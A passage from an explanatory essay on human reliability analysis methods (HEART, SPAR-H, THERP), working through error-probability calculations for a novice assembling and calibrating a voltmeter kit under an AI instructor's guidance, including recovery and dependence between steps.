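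The review is less informative about the EPCs that Bell and Williams kept. They count an EPC as fit for purpose if new evidence supports it or if they found nothing to challenge it. Their paper gives evidence for the eight new or revised multipliers but not for the multipliers of 17 and 3, so a reader cannot tell which reason applies to those two. Williams also developed HEART, and Williams's consultancy paid for part of the review. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but an independent check of the two multipliers that matter most for beginners would be useful.

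NARA comes closest to providing a second estimate of HEART's multipliers. Its developers drew on CORE-DATA, a database of human errors, and chose 20 for unfamiliarity, which is close to HEART's 17. For inexperience, the EPC that best describes a beginner, they chose 8, nearly three times HEART's 3. CORE-DATA is not public either, so outsiders can check neither figure, and nobody had independently assessed the database's quality when Chandler and colleagues wrote.

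Bell and Williams found another 160 papers that could add to the evidence on HEART's task types. They considered the types well supported, but wanted more research on the distributions of the error rates.

### Calibrating the voltmeter

Suppose an analyst treats the calibration stage as one task of type F, with a nominal HEP of 0.003. The follower has never done such work, so inexperience applies in full and its bracket is 3. Unfamiliarity is harder to judge. The situation is new, but the follower has set switches and read displays before, and the AI describes what ought to happen at each point. The analyst settles on a proportion of 0.4, which makes the bracket (17 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 7.4. The analyst leaves out irreversibility and poor feedback because the follower can always turn the adjusting screw back and the display responds at once. The result is

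HEP = 0.003 × 7.4 × 3 = 0.067

or about one failed calibration in 15.

Another analyst might choose a different proportion for unfamiliarity, and no rule determines which is right. A proportion of 0.2 gives an HEP of 0.038, and 0.8 gives 0.12. If the analyst reads the unfamiliarity EPC strictly and leaves it out, the HEP falls to 0.009. Bell and Holroyd suggest multiplying the range for type F by the same bracketed factors as the original estimate, which puts that estimate of 0.067 between about 0.02 and 0.16. This range does not account for uncertainty in the multipliers themselves.

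The same judgements give a much higher HEP in NARA. Its task type for calibrating equipment by following procedures also has a nominal HEP of 0.003, but with NARA's multipliers the bracketed terms become 8.6 and 8. The HEP is then 0.21, or about one failure in five.

It is also uncertain whether multiplying the brackets is right. HEART treats the EPCs as independent, but the follower's inexperience and unfamiliarity with the situation both come largely from never having done this before, so the product of 22 may be too large. According to the Energy Institute's guidance, however, bad conditions that occur together, such as inexperience and time stress, are likely to do more harm than even multiplication predicts. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger for people like the kit's follower.

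The formula also doesn't include the length of the job. An analyst who treated the entire kit as one type F task, with the same EPCs, would again get 0.067. Bell and Holroyd criticise the lack of guidance on how finely to divide a job.

### Counting novelty twice

Now suppose that the analyst decides that somebody who has never seen a voltmeter kit is doing totally unfamiliar work, and chooses type A. The nominal HEP is 0.55. If the analyst then adds the same two EPCs as before, the calculation is

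0.55 × 7.4 × 3 = 12.2

which Williams's rule turns into 1, or certain failure. That is an absurd prediction for an unhurried adult who is turning a screw and watching a display with an instructor's help.

Applying the unfamiliarity EPC to a type A task counts novelty twice, because the 0.55 is already the failure rate for people doing something totally unfamiliar. Bell and Holroyd list this "potential for double counting" among HEART's disadvantages, since the descriptions of the task types contain elements of the EPCs. The rule for results above 1 makes the error harder to notice, because the final answer is still a legitimate probability. With type A, a proportion of only about 0.05 for unfamiliarity is enough to reach certain failure.

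Type A already seems to include the effects of unfamiliarity and time shortage. If an analyst starts from type F and applies both at full strength, the HEP is 0.003 × 17 × 11 = 0.56, almost the same as the nominal figure for type A. This may be a coincidence, but it fits the description of type A as unfamiliar work done at speed. By the same logic, an analyst who uses type A should not add time shortage either.

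| Task type | EPCs | HEP |
|---|---|---|
| F | None | 0.003 |
| F | Inexperience in full | 0.009 |
| F | Inexperience in full, unfamiliarity at 0.4 | 0.067 |
| F | Inexperience in full, unfamiliarity in full | 0.15 |
| A | None | 0.55 |
| A | Inexperience in full, unfamiliarity at 0.4 | 12.2, treated as 1 |

Type F with the EPCs is the better choice for the kit. The follower has a procedure and is not working at speed, and the AI can explain what each adjustment does, so only the unfamiliarity in type A's description really fits. Type A would make more sense if the follower were rushing and didn't understand what a wrong adjustment could do. In that case, the analyst should leave the HEP at 0.55 and add nothing for novelty.

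## SPAR-H: two base rates and eight multipliers

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) has two types of task, roughly thinking and doing, whereas HEART has nine. Each type has a fixed nominal HEP. The analyst rates the same eight conditions for every task and multiplies the nominal HEP by the multiplier for each rating.

Researchers at the national laboratory in Idaho released the first version of SPAR-H in 1995 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose analysts needed a method that took less time and training than THERP. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) sets out the third version, whose multipliers are given below.

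### Diagnosis and action

SPAR-H divides a task into diagnosis, the thinking part, with a nominal HEP of 0.01, and action, the doing part, with a nominal HEP of 0.001. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), diagnosis covers everything from working out what has gone wrong in a reactor to simply deciding to act. Action covers only the execution, such as pressing a button or turning a dial.

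*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces both figures to older work. The 0.01 is THERP's probability that control room staff will fail to diagnose an abnormal event within 30 minutes. The 0.001 comes from WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor safety study, which estimated the probability that a person who has made the right decision will operate a switch in error. Several THERP entries have the same value, including the one for a step in a short written procedure.

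Most tasks involve both parts. The analyst calculates an HEP for diagnosis (D) and another for action (A), and combines them:

HEP = D + A − D × A

The subtraction avoids double-counting cases where both parts go wrong. When all conditions are nominal, the result is about 0.011, nearly all of it from diagnosis. Whaley and colleagues want analysts to include both parts by default and to justify leaving one out. The main exception is when the risk model already includes diagnosis as a separate event.

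It isn't obvious whether following an AI's instructions counts as action alone or as both diagnosis and action. The AI decides what should happen next, which is most of what diagnosis means in a control room. But the follower still has to understand the instruction and work out which object on the table it refers to. If an analyst counts that as diagnosis, the nominal HEP rises elevenfold.

### The eight conditions

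SPAR-H's eight PSFs have these levels in the 2005 version. Every PSF also has a nominal level, with a multiplier of 1.

| PSF | Levels worse than nominal | Levels better than nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: certain failure; barely adequate: × 10 | Extra: × 0.1; expansive: × 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme: × 5; high: × 2 | None |
| Complexity | High: × 5; moderate: × 2 | Obvious diagnosis: × 0.1 (diagnosis only) |
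| Experience and training | Low: × 10 for diagnosis, × 3 for action | High: × 0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available: × 50; incomplete: × 20; available but poor: × 5 | Designed to aid diagnosis: × 0.5 (diagnosis only) |
| Ergonomics (the design of equipment and displays) | Missing or misleading: × 50; poor: × 10 | Good: × 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: certain failure; degraded: × 5 | None |
| Work processes (planning, communication, supervision) | Poor: × 2 for diagnosis, × 5 for action | Good: × 0.8 for diagnosis, × 0.5 for action |

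Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to move a PSF away from nominal only if they know enough to judge it and it significantly influences the chance of failure. For example, the multiplier of 50 for a missing procedure would be wrong if the plant's staff can do the job perfectly well without one.

Procedures matter far more than experience in this table, at least for action. A person with little experience and good instructions has an action HEP of 0.003, compared with 0.05 for an experienced person who needs instructions and has none. If those numbers were right for beginners, they would be encouraging for anyone who hopes to replace training with a good instructor.

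The levels for procedures fit an AI instructor less well when the AI makes mistakes. Whaley and colleagues assign a multiplier of 20 to a procedure that lacks important information ("incomplete"), but 5 to one that contains wrong information ("available but poor"). An experienced operator may well notice a wrong instruction and ignore it, but a beginner will probably follow it, for example by putting a diode in backwards.

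Unlike HEART, SPAR-H has multipliers below one, and the largest reductions are for time. The kit's follower has no deadline, so an analyst could rate the available time as expansive and divide the HEP by 100. In THERP's table for diagnosing an abnormal event, where these multipliers originated, a crew with a whole day fails with probability 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for a crew with 30 minutes. A day of thought plausibly helps people understand a reactor, but there is much less reason to think a free afternoon would make somebody a hundred times less likely to pick up the wrong resistor, because a person who hasn't noticed a mistake won't use the extra time to correct it. Rating the available time as nominal is safer for the kit.

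Several favourable ratings together can produce an implausibly small HEP, so Whaley and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.00001. They point out that a man in his forties has about a one in a million chance of dying of a heart attack in any given hour. A calculated HEP of one in a million therefore leaves out a cause of failure that is as likely as the error itself.

### What counts as low experience

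The manual defines the low level of experience and training as "less than 6 months of experience and/or training". It adds that people at this level lack the knowledge and "deep understanding" to do the task adequately, have not practised it enough, or have not met a range of abnormal conditions.

Whaley and colleagues say that six months is not a firm rule. Someone who has trained intensively for five months may be better prepared than someone who has trained occasionally for years, and good training can make up for limited experience. A veteran's training can also be rated low if it didn't cover the situation or if the simulator behaved differently from the plant.

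Low is the lowest level, and its multipliers are the same however far below the threshold somebody falls. A reactor operator five months into the job and a person who has never held a soldering iron would both get multipliers of 10 for diagnosis and 3 for action. The definition describes the second person accurately, but it was written for the staff of a nuclear plant.

### Keeping the result below 1

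The multipliers can easily produce an impossible probability. Suppose a crew has to diagnose a problem with no procedure (× 50) and low experience (× 10). The product is 0.01 × 500 = 5. HEART would treat this as certain failure, but SPAR-H has a formula that brings the result back below 1:

HEP = N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

Here N is the nominal HEP and C is the product of the multipliers. For the crew, the formula gives 5 / 5.99, or about 0.83.

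The formula multiplies the odds of failure by C, not the probability. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 500 gives odds of 500 to 99, which is a probability of 500 / 599, again 0.83. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1. When N × C is small, multiplying the odds gives nearly the same answer as multiplying the probability.

The 2005 manual applies the formula whenever three or more PSFs are worse than nominal, but later guidance by Whaley and colleagues applies it only when the ordinary product would exceed 1. For a diagnosis by an inexperienced person under high stress, with moderate complexity, C is 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. The manual's rule then gives an error probability of 0.29, and the later guidance gives 0.40.

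Both rules can also give a harder task a lower HEP. A diagnosis with no procedure and high stress has an ordinary product of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so failure is certain, and neither rule requires the formula. If the task is also moderately complex, C rises to 200, both rules require the formula, and the HEP drops to 0.67. An analyst could avoid this by using the formula every time, which would give 0.50 before the added complexity and 0.67 after it.

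### Picking out the resistor

SPAR-H is intended for whole human failure events. The resistor step used to illustrate THERP is much smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.

If the analyst treats the step purely as action and rates everything except experience as nominal, the HEP is 0.001 × 3 = 0.003, or three wrong resistors in 1,000 attempts.

Now suppose that somebody needs the voltmeter within the hour and the resistors have coloured bands instead of printed labels. Whaley and colleagues put the feeling of being hurried under stress, so the analyst might rate stress as high (× 2). Reading coloured bands is somewhat harder than reading a label, so complexity might be moderate (× 2). The product of the multipliers is C = 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, and with three PSFs worse than nominal, the manual's formula gives

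HEP = 0.001 × 12 / (0.001 × 11 + 1) = 0.0119

The ordinary product is 0.012, so the formula makes almost no difference here.

A task can be simple for an expert and complex for a beginner, but an analyst who has already applied the multiplier for low experience should not also raise the complexity rating for inexperience. Whaley and colleagues warn against this double counting, which resembles the problem with novelty in HEART. The coloured bands are a legitimate reason to raise the rating because they make the step harder for everyone.

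Including diagnosis changes the results much more than any of these ratings:

| Conditions | Action only | Diagnosis and action |
|---|---|---|
| Everything nominal | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Low experience | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Low experience, high stress, moderate complexity | 0.0119 | 0.30 |

An error rate of one in ten seems far too high for a calm adult choosing a labelled part. The "obvious diagnosis" level would divide the diagnosis HEP by ten, but Whaley and colleagues reserve it for single, unambiguous events that the operators have met before, at least in training. Someone following an AI's instructions for the first time doesn't qualify, however clear the instructions are. On a strict reading, then, the analyst has to assign the same simple act an HEP of 0.10 if reading a label counts as diagnosis and 0.003 if it doesn't.

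### How much of SPAR-H is THERP

SPAR-H's action-only results are 0.003 for a calm novice choosing the resistor and 0.0119 for a hurried one. THERP gave 0.003 and 0.012, so the SPAR-H results look like strong support for it.

The two methods reach these numbers differently, though. For the calm follower, THERP's 0.003 comes entirely from the similarity of the parts, while SPAR-H's comes from tripling 0.001 for inexperience. For the hurried follower, both methods double the HEP for stress. THERP then doubles it again for inexperience, while SPAR-H doubles it again for complexity. If the resistors had printed labels, SPAR-H would give the hurried follower 0.006, half THERP's figure.

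More importantly, most of SPAR-H's numbers came from THERP in the first place. Boring and Blackman wrote their paper because the manual did not clearly explain the origin of the multipliers. Harold Blackman had helped to develop the method, so this is partly a reconstruction by one of its creators. They found these connections:

- The multipliers of 2 and 5 for stress are THERP's own values for skilled staff doing step-by-step tasks.
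- The multipliers of 2 and 5 for complexity come from THERP's table for responding to several alarms at once. Four simultaneous alarms have an HEP of 0.002 and six have an HEP of 0.005, compared with SPAR-H's nominal 0.001.
- The multiplier of 50 for missing procedures corresponds to a THERP entry of 0.05.
- The nominal level for procedures assumes a short list, with an HEP of 0.001. THERP's usual figure of 0.003 is for lists of more than ten steps, and the developers thought that many procedures were shorter than that.

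The last choice is a poor fit for a printed manual with 120 instructions, though it suits an AI that gives one instruction at a time.

In the 1995 version, the experience multiplier was 10 for low experience with poor training, for both kinds of activity. Boring and Blackman match it to THERP's multiplier for a novice doing a dynamic task under moderately high stress. THERP's 10 already includes the effect of stress, since a skilled person under the same conditions gets 5. SPAR-H applied the 10 to inexperience but had a separate multiplier for stress.

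For the 2005 version, Boring and Blackman compare SPAR-H's multipliers for low experience, 10 for diagnosis and 3 for action, with THERP's factor of two between novices and skilled staff. Boring and Blackman attribute the SPAR-H values to expert judgment, which the developers used to lower figures that seemed too cautious and raise others that seemed too small. The multiplier for action therefore fell from 10 to 3, while the one for diagnosis stayed the same. Boring and Blackman cite no new measurements of beginners for either value.

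SPAR-H also applies its experience multiplier to people who are calm, which THERP does not do for step-by-step work. Because high experience has a multiplier of 0.5, the gap between the least and most experienced people is a factor of 6 for action and 20 for diagnosis, compared with at most 2 in THERP.

Agreement between SPAR-H and THERP therefore does not independently confirm either. If THERP's figure for a short written procedure is three times too low, SPAR-H's nominal HEP for action probably is too. The main number SPAR-H adds for beginners is its developers' judgement, and comparing it with THERP cannot show whether it is accurate.

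A few multipliers have other sources. The developers consulted HEART for fitness for duty and poor work processes, and took the value for good work processes from another European method. Boring and Blackman say that THERP had no ready formula for favourable conditions in general, and that the developers relied on expert judgment and kept the effects small.

### Whether the conditions multiply

The product of the multipliers might be wrong even if each multiplier were right. Boring and Blackman repeat the manual's caution that the underlying data may not combine by multiplication and that the PSFs may not act independently. They call this an important question for further research and say that the method "does not guarantee valid HEP estimates".

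Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, cite a study by Boring in which analysts' ratings for available time and stress correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action. They suspect that the definitions overlap, because people who are short of time usually feel hurried. An analyst who rates both time and stress as bad may be counting one problem twice. The correlations do not prove this, since short time and high stress often occur together in real emergencies. They also do not measure how the two conditions combine to cause errors.

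For a beginner, the multipliers for experience, stress and complexity could overlap, because unfamiliarity may make a job more stressful and make it seem more complex. Multiplying by 3, 2 and 2 is reasonable only if each number represents a separate difficulty.

### A Norwegian proposal for higher multipliers

Karin Laumann and Martin Rasmussen, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, were adapting SPAR-H for the petroleum industry. They reviewed research on PSFs, interviewed consultants who had used the method, and read some of the consultants' analyses. They described their proposal as work in progress.

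They considered the largest multiplier for low experience, 10 for diagnosis, "very low" compared with HEART's multiplier for a similar condition, which they do not name. They presumably mean unfamiliarity, which has a multiplier of 17, since HEART's maximum for operator inexperience is only 3. The comparison is partly fair, because SPAR-H's definition of experience also covers whether the situation is new to the crew. They also argued that experience should have one of the highest multipliers because it is among the most important factors an organisation can influence. This is a weaker reason, since a condition can be easy to influence without having a large effect on errors.

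Their objection to the six-month threshold has better evidence behind it. They cite a meta-analysis by Quinones, Ford and Teachout, who found that job performance had a correlation of 0.43 with the amount of experience, such as how many times a person had done something, and 0.41 with experience of the particular task. Time in the job was a weaker predictor. Laumann and Rasmussen therefore wanted analysts to ask how often people had performed or practised the task in question, and proposed new levels:

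| Experience and training | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| A mismatch between the person's experience or training and the task | Certain failure |
| No training on the task or scenario | × 50 |
| Some experience or training, but low | × 10 |
| Experienced or trained on the task | × 1 |
| Extensive training on the task | × 0.5 |

This scale distinguishes somebody with no training from somebody with a little, which the original does not. It also gives experience as much weight as procedures, for which they kept the multiplier of 50 for having no procedures. They wanted failure to be treated as certain when operators follow strongly misleading procedures. SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 is much lower and seems less realistic for a beginner who trusts a wrong instruction. For available time, they called the multiplier of 0.01 "very optimistic" and proposed 0.1 as the most favourable level.

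The multiplier of 50 for untrained people is still a judgement. Laumann and Rasmussen don't derive it from the correlations, which cannot be converted directly into error multipliers, and they wanted experts to review the research and set new values. They also list one set of multipliers for experience, without SPAR-H's separate value for action.

If the multiplier of 50 applied to action as well, the calm follower would pick the wrong resistor 50 times in 1,000 instead of three. Adding diagnosis would bring the HEP to about 0.53. A multiplier that large may be reasonable for an untrained crew facing a gas leak on an oil platform, but it is very hard to believe that an adult with clear instructions would choose the wrong labelled part more than half the time.

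## From error rates to the chance of completing a long procedure

In THERP's event tree, the chance of getting through a job without an error is the product of the chances of success at each step. If all n steps have the same HEP, p, this simplifies to

P(success) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Swain and Guttmann give this equation for equal, independent tasks. When p is small, the result is close to e^(−np), where np is the expected number of errors in the whole job. A job with one expected error therefore succeeds about 37 percent of the time, whether it has 100 steps with an HEP of 0.01 or 1,000 steps with an HEP of 0.001.

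| HEP per step | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 693 steps |
| 0.003 | 86% | 74% | 55% | 22% | 231 steps |
| 0.01 | 61% | 37% | 13% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 0.03 | 22% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 23 steps |

A pessimist could argue from this table that long jobs will remain out of reach for anyone without training, even if AI instructions keep improving. A beginner who got 99 steps in 100 right with an AI's help would finish the 120-step voltmeter kit only 30 percent of the time, and a 500-step job less than 1 percent of the time. To finish the kit nine times in ten, the beginner could make only about one error in 1,140 steps. On this view, people will still drop things, misread labels and lose their place, however clear the explanations become.

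The arithmetic is correct, but the argument also assumes that the HEP describes a single step, that nobody corrects any errors, that every error makes the procedure fail, that errors occur independently, and that everyone following the instructions is equally error-prone. Most of these assumptions are doubtful, and relaxing them usually raises the estimated chance of completion, sometimes by a lot.

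### The three methods applied to all 120 steps

The simplest way to use the earlier results is to give every step of the kit the same HEP:

| Method and follower | HEP | Chance of 120 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| THERP, calm novice | 0.003 | 70% |
| SPAR-H (action only), calm, low experience | 0.003 | 70% |
| THERP, hurried novice | 0.012 | 23% |
| SPAR-H (action only), hurried, low experience, moderate complexity | 0.0119 | 24% |
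| HEART, calm, inexperienced, partly unfamiliar | 0.067 | 0.03% |

The person following the kit's instructions has no deadline, so the 70 percent results from THERP and SPAR-H apply. HEART's result is also for a calm follower and equals about one working voltmeter in 4,000 attempts. If an analyst using SPAR-H counted reading a label as diagnosis, the HEP of 0.10 would reduce the chance of success to a few in a million.

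THERP's 70 percent is slightly too high even by its own assumptions, because it leaves out the 0.001 chance of forgetting each spoken instruction. Including that chance lowers the result to 62 percent. The exponent should be the number of opportunities for error, which can exceed the number of steps.

It also treats soldering a joint as no harder than choosing a labelled resistor. If the 20 manual steps each have an HEP of 0.03 and the other 100 each have an HEP of 0.003, the chance of success is 40 percent. Using the average HEP of 0.0075 for every step gives 41 percent, so differences between steps, unlike differences between people, have little effect on the result as long as the average is right.

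### How much work one probability covers

The 0.03 percent chance of success calculated with HEART is wrong because it comes from applying the error probability of 0.067 repeatedly, although that figure was an estimate for the whole calibration stage. If an analyst applies it once to the entire kit, the chance of success is 93 percent.

Between these extremes, the answer depends on how many pieces the analyst cuts the job into:

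| Division of the job | HEART (0.067 each) | SPAR-H, calm (0.003 each) | SPAR-H, hurried (0.0119 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 93% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Four stages | 76% | 98.8% | 95% |
| Twelve groups of ten steps | 44% | 96% | 87% |
| 120 steps | 0.03% | 70% | 24% |

Nothing about the follower, the kit or the instructions changes from one row to the next.

HEART's failure probability of 0.067 for the 22-step calibration stage implies an average HEP of about 0.0031 per step, if every step has to go right. That is nearly the same as THERP's 0.003 for a calm novice, and if it held for the rest of the kit, the whole job would succeed 69 percent of the time. The agreement is partly luck, because the analyst chose a proportion of 0.4 for unfamiliarity. The other proportions considered earlier, 0.2 and 0.8, would imply about 0.002 and 0.006 per step. Still, HEART and THERP are much closer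 than the table of 120-step results suggests.

It is harder to tell how much of a procedure a SPAR-H probability covers, because SPAR-H applies to human failure events and the field has not settled how large these are. Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022), in *The Human Failure event*, trace the term to work done some twenty years after THERP and find no rigorous definition in HRA or in risk analysis more widely. The SPAR-H manual leaves the choice to the analyst, so an event could be as small as one failed task. Paglioni and colleagues propose reserving the term for the failure of an overarching objective. Under that definition, the kit has one human failure event, a voltmeter that doesn't agree with the reference source. Applying SPAR-H's action HEP to it once would predict that 997 in 1,000 calm beginners succeed, which is very hard to believe of people who have never soldered.

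This vagueness has caused trouble for decades. A European comparison of HRA methods in the 1980s took three rounds to get the teams analysing pieces of work similar enough for their results to be compared, according to *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events* (Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018).

Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Simulated Human Error Probability and Its Application to Dynamic Human Failure Events*, tested what happens when an analyst uses SPAR-H for the smaller tasks inside an event. They simulated generic tasks by randomly drawing a level for each of the eight PSFs, 5,000 times per task. In one version every level was equally likely, and in the other the levels occurred as often as in a database of real events. They then combined three tasks into one event in four ways.

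How the analyst combines the tasks' multipliers matters because they can differ greatly between tasks. In one of Herberger and Boring's examples, the stress multipliers for the three tasks are 5, 1 and 5. The event's stress multiplier is then 5 if the analyst uses the maximum or the median, 3.7 with the mean, and 25 with the product. The same task data produced very different HEPs for the event, and taking the maximum greatly overestimated them. Herberger and Boring conclude that SPAR-H's quantification breaks down unless analysts carefully control the size of the task, but they see no need to revisit existing analyses that apply it to whole events.

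They found that the median came closest to the HEPs of the individual tasks, but those HEPs aren't obviously the right target. If three tasks each have an HEP of 0.01 and all must go right, the event fails about 3 percent of the time, so a good estimate for the event should be well above the estimate for any one task.

The 2018 paper has the same difficulty. Boring and colleagues simulated a nuclear plant that loses its outside power supply and then its backup generators. Each of the two resulting human failure events contained about 25 procedure steps. The HEP per step was about 0.0028 in the first event and 0.0041 in the second. Boring and colleagues summarised each event by the median or mean of its steps, which gave the whole event the same HEP as a single step. If all 25 steps had to go right, compounding would give HEPs of 0.067 and 0.097 for the two events, about 24 times as high.

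They averaged the error rates to produce numbers comparable with those that analysts normally assign to whole events, and they call the paper a first attempt. They also point out that only some errors within an event have consequences. That is a good reason not to compound the error rates of every step, but an average doesn't measure how many errors matter. An event with 250 steps would get the same HEP as one with 25 if their average error rates were equal.

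For the kit, compounding makes sense for THERP's single actions but not for HEART's 0.067. SPAR-H took most of its numbers from THERP, so its 70 and 24 percent are best read as repeats of THERP's results.

### Recovery and harmless errors

If somebody catches and fixes a fraction r of the errors before they spoil the result, the probability of an uncorrected error on each step falls from p to p(1 − r), and

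P(success) = (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ

Swain and Guttmann use the same idea for a technician who tests a backup diesel generator every week. The technician forgets to reconnect it with probability 0.01, and an inspector who checks the work straight afterwards misses the mistake with probability 0.1. The generator is therefore left disconnected after one test in 1,000.

The effect on the 120-step kit is large:

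| HEP per step | No recovery | Half of errors fixed (r = 0.5) | Nine in ten fixed (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 70% | 84% | 96% |
| 0.012 | 23% | 49% | 87% |
| 0.03 | 3% | 16% | 70% |
| 0.067 | 0.03% | 2% | 45% |

Fixing half the errors has almost exactly the same effect as halving the length of the job. Fixing nine in ten makes a 120-step job about as hard as a 12-step one. At that recovery rate, a follower with an HEP of 0.03, who would otherwise almost always fail, becomes as reliable as THERP's calm novice. Compounding still occurs, but only for errors that nobody fixes. The pessimist therefore needs evidence about recovery as well as error rates.

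The formula uses one value of r for all errors, but in real jobs some errors are easier to recover from than others. A follower can easily turn a reversed diode round before soldering it, but may destroy it by trying afterwards. This is why Boring and colleagues want analysts to pair each error with its own chance of recovery instead of applying one recovery allowance to an entire event. The formula also assumes that checking does no damage, but a checker who wrongly rejects good work can persuade the follower to undo a correct step, which creates a new opportunity for error.

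Harmless errors reduce the effective HEP in the same way. If a fraction c of the uncorrected errors would spoil the result, the probability to compound is p(1 − r)c. In the control room example by Bell and Swain, nine of the 25 possible errors that the engineer classified would make the response fail. If one error in three matters for the kit, the hurried novice's success rate rises from 23 to 62 percent without any recovery, and to 79 percent if somebody also fixes half the errors.

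The right value of c is uncertain. Bell and Swain's nine in 25 is a count of kinds of error, regardless of how often each occurs, and Rook's solder splashes and holes had very different chances of causing a failure. In the kit, screws of the same size are interchangeable, and the follower looks again at a part sorted into the wrong pile when placing it. A wrong resistor on the finished board is much more likely to cause a failure.

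### When errors come together

The compounding formula assumes that success or failure on one step doesn't change the chance of error on any other. In THERP, this is called zero dependence. Swain and Guttmann usually assume it for the individual steps of a written procedure, provided the person has begun the task and is using the instructions. They define four higher levels of dependence for other cases.

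Each level specifies how far an error on one step moves the next step's HEP towards 1. If the next step has an HEP of k on its own, then

HEP after an error = a + (1 − a) × k

HEP after a success = (1 − a) × k

where a is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. For a hurried novice with k = 0.012, the results are as follows:

| Dependence | HEP after an error | HEP after a success | Chance of 120 steps without an error |
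|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.012 | 0.012 | 23% |
| Low | 0.061 | 0.0114 | 25% |
| Moderate | 0.153 | 0.0103 | 29% |
| High | 0.506 | 0.006 | 48% |
| Complete | 1 | 0 | 98.8% |

With high dependence, a novice who has just made a mistake has about an even chance of making another. Higher dependence raises the chance of finishing the job because it concentrates the errors in fewer kits, leaving more kits with none. The expected number of errors is the same in every row, 120 × 0.012 = 1.44 per kit, but a second error in a kit that is already ruined does no further harm.

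The effect reverses when a job needs only one of several actions to go right. Swain and Guttmann give the example of two neighbouring valves, where opening either one is enough to make a system work. If an operator forgets to open each valve with probability 0.01 and the errors are independent, both stay shut one time in 10,000. If forgetting one always means forgetting the other, both stay shut one time in 100.

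Checking is a case of this kind, because an error goes uncorrected only if both the follower and the checker fail. Suppose the hurried novice makes an error with probability 0.012 and an independent checker misses it with probability 0.1. The check raises the kit's success rate to 87 percent. With high dependence between the error and the check, the checker's probability of missing the error rises to 0.55, and the success rate is only 45 percent.

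Dependence can vary with how somebody checks their work. In another example, a person filling in a tax return adds up a column, then immediately adds it again in the same direction, and Swain and Guttmann assign this check high dependence. Adding in the opposite direction lowers the dependence, and waiting a day removes it for arithmetic. But someone who has misunderstood an ambiguous instruction will probably misunderstand it again the next day. The person following the kit would have the same difficulty checking a step they never understood.

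#### A bad setup

Sometimes one error causes a whole series of others directly. In Swain and Guttmann's calibration example, a technician connects test equipment and uses it to check three instruments in a reactor. The technician sets up the equipment wrongly with probability 0.01, which makes all three instruments appear to need adjustment. Nothing seems strange about the first. When the second also needs adjusting, they judge that nine technicians in ten will become suspicious and find the mistake. Those who don't will adjust the third as well. The chance that all three end up wrong is therefore

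0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001

If the technician made three independent errors, each with probability 0.01, the chance would be one in a million.

A person following the kit's instructions turns four adjusting screws while comparing the voltmeter with one reference source. If the source is on the wrong setting, all four adjustments will be wrong, even if the person turns each screw perfectly. This counts as one error when calculating the chance that the job succeeds. It is less certain that anyone will discover the error, because a technician may become suspicious from knowing how rarely two instruments drift at once, but a beginner doesn't know how much adjustment is normal.

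Swain and Guttmann chose 0.1 for this example by judgment because their five levels did not describe the situation well. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has since developed a method called IDHEAS-G, in which the analyst starts from a similar question and identifies how the first failure changes the context of the actions that follow.

#### The evidence for the five levels

Swain and Guttmann chose the spacing of the levels because it gave believable answers. They considered putting low dependence a quarter of the way from zero to complete dependence, but for two tasks with HEPs of 0.01 this raised the chance of failing both from 0.0001 to 0.0025, which they thought was too large an increase. They called the final values interim and expected better data to replace them. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*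 that analysts have instead used the values unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park estimated *a* from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20 to 100 percent, and five were close to 50 percent or higher. That suggests considerably more dependence than the zero that THERP assumes for steps in a procedure. But each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 students. In every pair, one or two of them failed both actions, so the list contains no pair without any dependence. Yang and Park describe their analysis as preliminary.

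The equations also have a mathematical flaw. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) gives the example of two events with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.04. Even if the second happens only when the first does, it can follow the first at most 5.7 percent of the time (0.04 / 0.7). Under THERP's complete dependence, it would follow every time. This conflict doesn't arise when both events are equally likely, as in the kit calculation, where every step has the same HEP.

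They also criticise the lack of negative dependence, in which an error makes the next one less likely. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that people often take more care after a mistake, and that success can make them overconfident, but they considered such cases fairly rare in nuclear plants. Extra care can't save a kit that an uncorrected error has already spoiled. But if somebody has fixed the error, a more careful follower is more likely to finish the remaining steps.

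### Differences between people

An average HEP of 0.012 could describe a group in which everyone makes 12 errors in 1,000 steps, or one in which half the people make one error in 1,000 steps and the other half make 23. The uniform group would finish the kit 23 percent of the time. In the mixed group, the careful half would finish it 89 percent of the time and the error-prone half 6 percent of the time, for an overall success rate of 47 percent.

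Both groups make the same number of errors, but in the mixed group most errors fall on kits that would have failed anyway, much as they do when dependence between steps is high. Swain and Guttmann treat skill as one source of dependence because it influences everything a person does.

The difference grows with the length of the job. With 500 steps, the uniform group succeeds 0.2 percent of the time and the mixed group 30 percent of the time. Almost all of the mixed group's successes come from its careful members. For long jobs, the share of people with very low error rates can matter far more than the average error rate, so readers of an experiment that reports only the average may badly underestimate how many people would finish.

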